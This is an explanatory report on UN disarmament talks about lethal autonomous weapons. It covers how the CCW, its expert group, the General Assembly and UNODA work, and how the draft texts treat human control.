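# UN disarmament discussions on AI weapons and human control

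## Which UN bodies discuss AI weapons, and what can each decide?

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

Autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots" in newspapers, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, mostly under a treaty known as the CCW. Since late 2024, the UN General Assembly in New York has also taken up other military uses of AI. After the November decision, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground", while Anews's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High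 Representative for Disarmament Affairs, calling the same decision a "significant achievement". To judge between these views, readers need to know what the conference had the power to decide. Several UN bodies discuss the subject under different rules, and most of what they produce has no legal force.

### Basic terms

Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the Geneva talks, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes them more plainly as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. One example is a loitering munition that circles over an area until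 it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the radar. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar or the moment of the attack.

A decision-support system might search hours of drone video for vehicles that look like artillery and propose them as targets to an officer, who then decides whether to order a strike. Because a person makes that decision, the software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however much the officer relies on it. This is one reason the UN now has a separate discussion of military AI.

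International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. IHL already applies to any weapon a state uses, so a new instrument on autonomous weapons would add to existing law.

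### The CCW and its protocols

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), known as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), is a framework treaty that bans no weapon by itself. Its articles deal with joining, amending and leaving, while separate protocols contain the restrictions on particular weapons. The five protocols cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want a further protocol on autonomous weapons.

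A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and can add others later. The United Nations' register entry for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* lists 128 parties, and the protocols they have accepted vary considerably. The United States, for example, joined in March 1995 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until January 2009. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it covers only the states that have done so. Under Article 7, states in a war that have accepted a protocol remain bound by it in their relations with each other, but a state that has not accepted it can claim its protection only if it accepts and applies the rules itself. If the main military powers did not accept a protocol on autonomous weapons, it could still become law,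 but it would not bind them.

The Convention is also weak on enforcement. When China signed in 1981, it complained that the text did not provide for supervision or verification of violations, and that this weakened its binding force. France and Italy voiced similar regrets. The parties later agreed on a compliance mechanism, which depends on governments' reports about themselves.

### How the parties decide

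The parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN's disarmament office, says that consensus means no state formally objects. This is less than unanimity, since a government may dislike half of a document, let it pass, and then put its reservations on the record. In July 2025, for instance, the United States allowed a UN working group on information and communications technologies to adopt its final report, then dissociated itself from several paragraphs.

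The parties to the CCW follow a practice of deciding matters of substance by consensus, and as AP noted, any single country can block an agreement. The word "consensus" does not appear in the treaty's articles, as the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out before an earlier conference. Article 8 says only that states shall adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the conference's rules of procedure provided for votes on a number of points. A majority of the parties, if it numbers at least eighteen, can also have a conference convened to consider a new protocol.

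The parties take these decisions at a regular annual meeting and, about every five years, at a Review Conference, which examines how the treaty is working and sets the programme for the following years. The November 2026 meeting was the seventh Review Conference. Even procedural matters require consensus. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of that year's annual meeting, three of the regional groups told the secretariat in September that they could not identify a candidate for chairperson. One of them, the Non-Aligned Movement, eventually nominated a Ugandan ambassador, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of the planned three. The parties approved him through a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline.

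### The Group of Governmental Experts and its mandate

Most of the detailed work on LAWS takes place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations. All parties to the CCW may attend, and observers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), universities and campaign groups also contribute. The General Assembly creates groups with the same name on other subjects, but those consist of a limited number of appointed experts who advise the Secretary-General. Like the CCW group, they work by consensus on matters of substance, and Ebo and Prizeman mention cases in which one expert's objection prevented a report.

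The GGE on LAWS cannot adopt a protocol. It writes a report for the parties to the CCW, who decide what to do with it. What the report may cover depends on the group's mandate, the agreed sentence or paragraph that sets what a UN group may work on, by when, and with what kind of result. Under the 2023 mandate, the group meets for ten days a year.

Diplomats spend a great deal of time on the wording of a mandate, because a delegation can object to any work that goes beyond it. The December 2021 mandate, included in a document that the United Nations (2022) issued for the GGE, told the group to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties replaced this with a mandate to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A speech in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls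 this a "carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could draft something that resembled one under "elements of an instrument", while opponents had the assurance, in "without prejudging its nature", that they had not agreed to a treaty. The November 2026 decision uses the 2021 verb "elaborate", but now applies it to an instrument instead of possible measures.

### The General Assembly and the First Committee

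All 193 members of the United Nations have a seat in the General Assembly in New York, including those that never joined the CCW. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. Every autumn, governments submit draft resolutions to the committee, which votes on them and sends those it approves to the full Assembly for adoption. The committee needs only a majority of the states voting to approve a text, so no single government can block one there.

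The committee votes often, while the Assembly's legal and budget committees seldom do. Ebo and Prizeman count 63 drafts that it adopted at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. Delegations called a vote on 49 of them and held another 160 votes on individual paragraphs.

The Assembly's resolutions are generally recommendations, and the number of votes in favour does not change a state's obligations under international law. But the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene meetings, or start treaty negotiations under its own rules, which allow voting as a last resort. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the First Committee has begun to favour such negotiations because some states are frustrated with consensus. Mexico told the committee in October 2024 that consensus could no longer be "an imperative". In October 2026, by the ICRC's count, 163 states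 supported a First Committee resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. A month later in Geneva, many of the same states had to accept a weaker decision because the CCW decides by consensus.

### The Conference on Disarmament

A third forum, the Conference on Disarmament, also sits in Geneva and works by consensus, but it is separate from the CCW and has only 65 members. In 1978 the General Assembly affirmed the need for a single disarmament negotiating body of limited size, and the Conference has had that role since. It has produced no treaty since the 1990s. Mexico has blamed the paralysis on what it calls the veto power over procedural issues.

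The Conference on Disarmament does not host the talks on LAWS, but the two are easy to confuse because governments often send the same ambassador to both. For example, Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, was also the Dutch permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament.

### UNODA and UNIDIR

Two UN organisations with similar names take part in these discussions, and neither has a vote. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), headed by Nakamitsu, is part of the UN Secretariat. UNODA's staff service the meetings and advise the Secretary-General. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous research institute in Geneva. Its researchers publish studies and organise events, and their findings do not commit the Secretariat or any government. According to the list of participants in the 2025 annual meeting, the secretary of the meeting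 and her two colleagues came from UNODA's Geneva branch, while UNIDIR's representatives attended as observers.

### What the documents are worth

These bodies and the events around them produce many documents, and readers can easily mistake a summary for an agreement. The table below lists the kinds of document from weakest to strongest.

| Document | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
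| Side-event summary | Only the organisers | Nobody | An institute's notes on a lunchtime panel |
| Chair's text | The chair | Nobody; delegations can reopen any line | GGE rolling text, December 2025 |
| Consensus report | All participating states, in the sense that none objects | Nobody in law; the parent body decides what to do with it | GGE report, 4 September 2026 |
| General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, as a rule | States: generally nobody. It can give tasks to the UN Secretariat | First resolution on LAWS, December 2023 |
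| Political declaration | The states that endorse it | Those states, as a political promise only | Pact for the Future, September 2024 |
| Protocol or treaty | Under the CCW, no state may object to the text; each then accepts it individually | The states that accept it, in law | CCW protocol on blinding lasers |

Only the last row is law. The others are ordered by political weight, and a diplomat could reasonably dispute that order. A consensus report ranks below a resolution because a resolution comes from a body of all UN members and can start new work. But once every government has let a phrase in a consensus report pass, negotiators treat it as "agreed language" and reuse it in later documents without starting the argument again. Ebo and Prizeman note that phrases from a text that went to a vote are less likely to be treated this way, and that states sometimes go back on language they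 once accepted.

The distinction between a resolution and a declaration can also be unclear. The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, by resolution. Russia had proposed an amendment, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia distanced itself from the result and said the Pact was only a declaration, which created no new mandates or obligations.

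A text can lose content as it moves from one stage to the next. The rolling text of December 2025 opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so even passages that looked settled remained open. The GGE turned a later version into its report of 4 September 2026. A few days later, the parties met to prepare the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that session, records Austria's delegate welcoming the report but complaining that important paragraphs had gone after a few delegations brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The report changed no state's obligations. It recommended that the Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide, again by consensus, on the group's future work.

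### From expert meetings to a three-year mandate

The CCW took up the subject in 2013, when its parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the chairpersons submitted reports on the meetings "under their own responsibility" (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). The 2016 meeting also agreed on recommendations to the Review Conference.

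That conference, in December 2016, followed the recommendations and created the GGE. The group's first task was to meet for ten days in 2017, under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, and report to the annual meeting. The parties then renewed and reworded the mandate several times. In November 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate its set of elements and report to the seventh Review Conference. They said they preferred that it finish before the end of 2025, but it needed nearly all of the three years.

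At almost the same time, in December 2023, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on LAWS, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report back. From then on, governments discussed the subject both in the General Assembly, where a majority could pass nonbinding resolutions, and in a forum where any party could block a decision.

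## What does the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs do in these debates?

UNODA's Geneva branch services the CCW, and its New York headquarters carries out many of the tasks that the General Assembly gives the Secretary-General, such as collecting governments' views and reporting on them. The office also runs training programmes. Its head, Nakamitsu, speaks publicly in favour of rules on autonomous weapons, which can be awkward for the office because the governments whose meetings it services disagree about whether such rules should be binding.

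### The Implementation Support Unit

In 2009 the parties to the CCW created an Implementation Support Unit (ISU) within UNODA's Geneva branch. It has two mid-level professional posts, one at the UN's P-3 grade and one at P-4. The ISU's *Rapport de l’Unité d’appui à l’application* (2025) describes what its staff did between September 2024 and September 2025.

The GGE on LAWS held two sessions in that period. For each, the unit drew up the draft agenda and programme of work, helped the chair prepare working papers, and advised him on procedure and substance. It also organised informal consultations around the sessions, and four more between them at the chair's request. For the annual meetings of the parties, the staff register delegates, publish documents, ask the regional groups to suggest candidates for chair, and coordinate the side events. Governments email the unit any working papers they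 want to circulate. UNODA asked for papers at least a week before the November 2025 meeting so staff had time to format them.

Some of this work is closer to diplomacy than to administration. The unit helped the chairperson of the 2024 annual meeting draft a First Committee resolution on the CCW and consult other governments about it. UNODA officials can therefore help write a text that a government submits under its own name. They also draft letters encouraging more states to accept the CCW's protocols, and they help run a sponsorship programme for delegates who might not otherwise attend. In 2025 the unit briefed the sponsored delegates on 5 March and 2 September, and the GGE's chair came to explain the group's work on its set of elements.

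### Unpaid contributions

The parties pay for this work through annual contributions. For 2025 the UN invoiced them for $1,362,200, and by 31 August they had paid 91.4 per cent. They still owed $117,469 for 2025 and $169,049 from earlier years. In 2019 the parties set up a working capital fund, which takes voluntary contributions, to cover such gaps. It held $407,504 when the unit wrote its report, more than the two debts together, but the unit still urged governments to pay at the start of each year.

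The documents show no sign that the talks on LAWS lost time for lack of money. According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. That is the full amount its mandate provided.

The annual meeting of November 2025 was cut from three days to one. Although the UN was short of cash at the time, the only reason given in its final report is that the Non-Aligned Movement nominated the chairperson on the understanding that the meeting would be shortened. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025), written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives the same explanation. The sessions dropped included a presentation on contributions and the financial outlook, which the provisional programme (United Nations, 2025) had scheduled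 to follow the GGE chair's update on 13 November. At the shortened meeting, the parties scheduled the 2026 sessions "subject to available resources", a proviso they had also used the year before, and recalled an earlier appeal to governments to pay what they owed.

### Meetings ordered by the General Assembly

When the Assembly decides to hold a meeting on disarmament, UNODA usually has to organise it. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 called for three days of informal exchanges on military AI. On 2 April 2026, UNODA (2026) sent governments a note saying the exchanges would take place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, and Nakamitsu (2026) invited universities, campaign groups and companies by letter.

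The resolution also required the office to give the First Committee "a written factual summary" of the exchanges. Because the summary must be factual, UNODA has little room to make recommendations in it. The Secretary-General has more freedom to make them in his own reports, which the office prepares for him.

### How a Secretary-General's report comes about

The most important of these reports for autonomous weapons, A/79/88, originated in resolution 78/241. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) recounts that Austria introduced the resolution in the First Committee with 43 co-sponsors and 152 states voted for it in the General Assembly on 22 December 2023. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

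The resolution requested that the Secretary-General ask governments for their views and submit "a substantive report reflecting the full range of views received". It also requested that he invite international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry to contribute, and include their replies in an annex.

UNODA sent out the invitations on 1 February 2024. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), dated 1 July, includes the replies that arrived by 25 May in its annexes. The office promised to post later replies on its website. The main report fills only about fifteen of the document's 179 pages, and nearly all the rest are replies.

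Published counts of the replies differ. The annexes contain 75, of which 43 are from single governments, two are joint texts by groups of states, one is from the European Union, and 29 are from the ICRC and civil society. In August 2024, Stop Killer Robots counted 91, including 58 from states and organisations of states, and Human Rights Watch (2024) gave the same totals. Late replies probably account for most of the difference. For example, Brazil and Bosnia and Herzegovina appear in the campaign's overview but have no separate entries in the annexes.

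The number of replies is also a poor measure of how many governments they represent. One joint text is a 2023 summit communiqué in the name of 22 Ibero-American countries. Costa Rica and Guatemala belong to both joint groups and also replied individually, so each appears three times.

### What the office summarised

UNODA's summary of the governments' replies takes up paragraphs 4 to 87 and does not attribute opinions to individual governments. It uses phrases such as "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed". It covers definitions, legal and ethical concerns, security risks, possible military benefits, and proposals for what to do next. The possible benefits include greater precision, less danger to soldiers, and fewer mistakes caused by an operator's physical or mental state. The summary includes arguments used by both supporters and opponents of a treaty.

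This method conceals how much support each position has. On the main question, the summary reports that "several States" called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and that "several States" considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Stop Killer Robots counted 35 of the 58 replies from states and their organisations as clearly in favour of a binding instrument. The campaign has an interest in a high figure, and its count includes replies that came too late for the annexes. Even with a generous allowance for this, a reader of the summary alone could not have guessed that there were so many supporters.

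UNODA can answer that the Assembly asked for the full range of views, not a tally. The replies are also hard to count, because some governments supported a treaty only inside the CCW, while others wanted prohibitions without saying whether they should be binding. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* describes a further division in the summary, between governments that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW and those prepared to pursue a treaty elsewhere. The annexes show which government said what. Australia, for example, argued that humanitarian law contains no express requirement to keep a weapon under human control, while Cuba called for the "urgent adoption" of a treaty.

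### What the Secretary-General added

In the last six paragraphs, written in the first person, Secretary-General António Guterres calls machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and says that international law should ban them. He asks governments to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026.

The instrument Guterres describes would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used lawfully under international humanitarian law. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The wording is ambiguous about whether a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, or only one. If it must meet both, a system that operated without oversight but could be used lawfully would only be regulated. Guterres's statement that machines should not have the power to take lives suggests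 that he wanted a wider ban.

He also urged the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's work as soon as possible, and asked states outside the Convention to join it or attend as observers. He encouraged the General Assembly to keep discussing the subject, and suggested that governments hold informal consultations on the report.

After the report was published, René Holbach of UNODA presented its main text and the governments' replies at a UN briefing in May 2025. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots then presented the 29 replies from the ICRC and civil society, according to the group's *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025). UNODA used the same format a year later for the report on military AI, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*.

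### Training and outreach

UNODA also tries to reach people who develop AI and may never have thought about weapons. Since early 2023, it has worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and conflict, on teaching materials for science and engineering courses. Their main publication so far is UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, published on 31 July 2025.

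The handbook is about the misuse of civilian technology. For example, a research group might write software that helps a drone find people after an earthquake, and an armed group could adapt it to find people to attack. The handbook is meant to help researchers recognise such risks early and decide what to publish, who to share their work with, and what safeguards to add.

UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* lists Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer, among the programme's staff. He also visits universities. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* reports that he met researchers from Princeton University's programme on science and global security on 13 October 2025.

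This work has little direct connection with the talks on LAWS. The training UNODA's Geneva branch offers diplomats is more closely related. The branch and UNIDIR jointly run a course for new disarmament officials, in which the ISU's staff explain how the CCW works.

### The joint appeal and the 2026 target

Guterres's call for a treaty by 2026 became widely known through a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They issued it on 5 October 2023, about six weeks before the CCW's parties gave the GGE its three-year mandate. In ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked world leaders to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. They argued that general rules already apply to these weapons, but that states can interpret those rules differently without a specific agreement.

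They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and to restrict all others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The restrictions would limit what kinds of target a weapon could strike, and where, when, for how long and on what scale a force could use it. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

Guterres and Spoljaric gave weapons controlled by machine-learning algorithms as an example of unacceptable weapons, describing the algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is loose, because machine learning adjusts a program's internal parameters using examples, and engineers can fix those parameters before anyone uses the weapon. Much of today's image-recognition software relies on machine learning, so a strict reading of the passage would prohibit a large share of the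 systems under discussion.

Guterres kept to the 2026 date in his report of July 2024. On 25 August 2026, with no negotiations under way, he and Spoljaric renewed the appeal. In the new text, which the ICRC published in full, they write that negotiations "must begin now" and that 2026 "must mark a turning point". They call the November Review Conference "the clearest path available" but give no date for finishing a treaty. They also leave out the original appeal's passage on machine learning and its detailed restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted that the renewed appeal did not call for a blanket ban, but the original had not called for one either.

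Guterres softened his request again on 16 November, when he called on governments to "move towards negotiating" a legally binding instrument. He made the call in a video message to the Review Conference, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Three years earlier, he had asked for a finished treaty.

Press reports have obscured this change. For example, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stated that Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations, but he had wanted them finished by then. Anews reported that Nakamitsu acknowledged the original target after the conference and urged governments to pursue "the strongest possible" instrument within the two years they now had. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to set a new date.

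### Can the same office serve everyone and take a side?

A government that opposes a treaty has reason to worry about these appeals. The legal form of an instrument was one of the main disputes in the GGE, and the 2023 mandate deliberately left it open. The Secretary-General had already taken a public position on the question, and officials who work under him advised the group's chair on substance and helped the chair prepare papers. Even if they were completely impartial, a delegation that disliked a draft could wonder whose preferences it reflected. Because the group works by consensus, one delegation with such doubts can block agreement.

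Supporters of a treaty also cited the appeal at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, where the delegates of Austria, Panama and Cuba used it to argue for negotiations. Russia, India and the United States did not mention it. The Russian delegate said that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, India wanted more time for deliberation, and the United States wanted to continue clarifying how existing law applies.

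Critics can make a more specific complaint about the 2024 report. In his conclusions, Guterres wrote of "widespread recognition" that human control is essential, and "therefore" reaffirmed the need to preserve it. Yet some governments had told UNODA that meaningful human control was not a useful focus, as the office recorded earlier in the report. Guterres's sentence is defensible because "widespread" does not mean unanimous, but he was using the governments' replies to support a conclusion that several of them had not accepted.

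Defenders of the practice can cite the UN Charter, which gives the Secretary-General more than an administrative role. Article 99 allows him to bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. It seems reasonable for him to warn about weapons as well as wars. He can also be impartial towards governments while caring about what happens to civilians. In the report, he put his opinions in a separate section under his own name, so readers could distinguish them from the views of governments.

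Guterres also supported the CCW, the forum that most opponents of a treaty prefer. Russia and India both told the September meeting that autonomous weapons should be discussed in the CCW. Guterres asked more states to join it in 2024, and in 2026 he and Spoljaric pointed governments to its Review Conference. If he had only wanted a treaty as quickly as possible, he might have told its supporters to leave the CCW and negotiate on their own.

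The appeals do not seem to have damaged the office's work in Geneva. The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, ten days after Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their call, and both Russia and the United States welcomed the result. A government that had lost confidence in the process could have blocked the consensus. The American delegate also thanked the ISU, though this is weaker evidence because diplomats routinely thank secretariats. But the appeals did not persuade the main opponents. In October 2026 the United States and Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations.

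### What the office cannot do

UNODA's influence depends on advice, drafting and persuasion. Under Article 8 of the CCW, only a party can propose an amendment or a new protocol, so Nakamitsu has to find a government to introduce any proposal she wants considered. Governments, the European Union and the ICRC submitted nineteen working papers for the November 2025 meeting, and UNODA submitted none. The Secretariat's documents for that meeting covered matters such as the agenda, the ISU's activities and the estimated costs.

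The office has no vote, so it cannot join or block a consensus in the CCW. The rolling text belonged to the GGE's chair, who could accept or ignore advice from UNODA's staff.

UNODA cannot extend a mandate. In September 2026, after the Group of Governmental Experts had delivered its report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the parties that the next step was up to them. Their ideas about it varied widely. Panama said that if the group was only going to repeat its earlier discussions, it should meet for no more than five days. The United States thought that developing an instrument would almost certainly take several years, with more sessions per year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. UNODA could estimate what each option would cost and find meeting rooms, but it could not have reconvened the group if the parties had failed to agree on a new mandate in November.

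## What does human control mean in the UN texts?

Governments that want a treaty and governments that oppose one both say that people must keep control of autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control. The Russian delegate called human control important for compliance with humanitarian law and said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript. Both positions are compatible with the UN texts, which describe human control in several ways but don't specify how much is enough.

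### The guiding principles of 2019

The parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles on LAWS in November 2019, ten of which already existed. According to SIPRI, the GGE added the other, principle (c), that year because delegations were paying more attention to human control. The principle refers to "human–machine interaction" rather than human control, and this interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with IHL. It can take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life, and the amount needed depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

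An engineer who limits a missile to certain radar signals and an officer who confirms each target on a screen are both interacting with a weapon. A state could therefore claim to follow principle (c) by relying on careful design and testing, even if nobody is involved at the time of the attack. Another principle requires people to remain responsible for decisions, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but it does not specify what those people must know or do.

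The GGE was more specific in its May 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group wanted states to limit the types of target a weapon can engage, limit the duration and scope of its operations, and train its operators. The rolling text later included these limits in more detail.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many states prefer the term "meaningful human control". It mainly means that whoever orders an attack should understand the target, the surroundings and the weapon well enough to answer for the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the GGE in March, argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control.

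The formula also affects weapon design. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked governments to keep provisions that would make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander can hardly judge an attack in advance if even the weapon's engineers can't predict how it will behave.

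The phrase "meaningful human control" sets no threshold for how much control is enough. If an officer approves a hundred targets at four seconds each, a person has approved every strike, but few people would call that control meaningful. Forty seconds might be enough to check a tank in an empty field but far too little to check a house.

### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

The GGE's rolling text of December 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not contain the word "meaningful". Under the phrase it uses, the control required varies with the circumstances. That wording is close to American military policy. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, calls for an appropriate level of human judgement.

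The United States nevertheless objected to the GGE's phrase. In 2025 the chair circulated a background paper on it, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The American delegation replied that the term was new, that IHL did not require it, and that governments understood it differently. It also opposed treating judgement and control as a single standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to detail the existing rules of IHL and specific measures for applying them to autonomous weapons.

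### The rolling text of 18 December 2025

The December text of the GGE on LAWS has five parts, and its verbs range from "must" to "should". In such a text, "should" marks a recommendation, which a state can decline without breaking a rule.

Part I characterises LAWS. A system can fall within the characterisation even if a person has set the target parameters, and even if a force uses the system only to destroy objects or cause injury. The group kept the option of changing the characterisation later and excluding certain types of system. An opening phrase limiting the characterisation to the CCW is in square brackets, which mark disputed wording in diplomatic drafts.

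Part II restates general law. IHL applies to both the development and use of LAWS, and its obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Part III contains the prohibitions and the provisions on human control. It bans the use of LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also bans using any LAWS to attack civilians or civilian objects, or when people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. Most of this repeats existing law. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer goes further and would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they cannot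 use lawfully. States could keep the minimum number they need for training and countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

The sentence on human control is weaker than the prohibitions. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, in particular IHL. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

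- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and pays due regard to ethical considerations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements;
- a safeguard against the system significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct or similar mechanism;
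- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects".

The safeguard on mission parameters has a practical basis. A weapon that learns and alters its program in real time would no longer be the weapon that engineers had tested. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces almost certainly could not carry out the necessary testing on such a weapon.

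Part IV deals with the period before deployment and, where applicable, the rest of the weapon's life. States should review whether the weapon is lawful, and review it again after changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets. They should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and their commanders. They should also reduce bias in data sets and people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias). Part IV also refers to context-appropriate judgement and control "across the lifecycle", so the phrase covers more than the moment of attack.

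The introductory line to Part IV describes all of its measures as additional to states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to delete those words because it wanted the measures to become legal obligations themselves.

Part V, on accountability, uses "must" more often. States must ensure individual accountability, suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, and have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. They "should" also provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. A state could therefore be required to hold an operator accountable but only encouraged to give that operator an understandable interface.

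### From the December text to the September report

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the text several times in 2026. A new version went out on 5 June, a draft report containing it on 7 July, and a paper of further suggestions on 11 August. He gave these dates at the opening of the last session on 31 August, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and told delegations that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours. According to UNODA's list of documents, a revised draft report followed on 3 September.

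On 4 September the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 pm. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline but keep its date. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September, while the chair dated the adoption of the report to 4 September.

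The main differences between the two texts are as follows.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Set of elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | The system can engage a target without an operator's intervention; non-lethal use does not exclude it | The system is capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Manufacture and transfer | Restricted for LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | Paragraph dropped in the draft of 3 September |
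| Control formula | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethics | Commanders should ensure "due regard" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of these terms | Added to the 2026 drafts, removed before adoption |

Human Rights Watch lists the removal of "predictability" and related terms among the setbacks of the final session. The terms were fairly recent additions, since the December text contains none of them. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September Peru still welcomed the requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability was no longer listed with them. Delegations must therefore have removed the other three in roughly the last day and a half.

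The chair had earlier removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer from the draft of 3 September. Cuba said the paragraph had majority support in the room, and New Zealand thought there were still ways to save its substance. The Philippines regretted the deletion but accepted the chair's reasons. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had before that been willing to accept the paragraph if future negotiators worked out the exceptions for countermeasures.

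The wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" could apply to both nouns in the earlier version, but it applies only to "judgement" in the new one. A government could therefore argue that automatic safeguards inside the weapon count as control. Docherty had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the change because the text clarified that humans exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript. The new wording also separates judgement from control, which the United States had not wanted treated as one standard.

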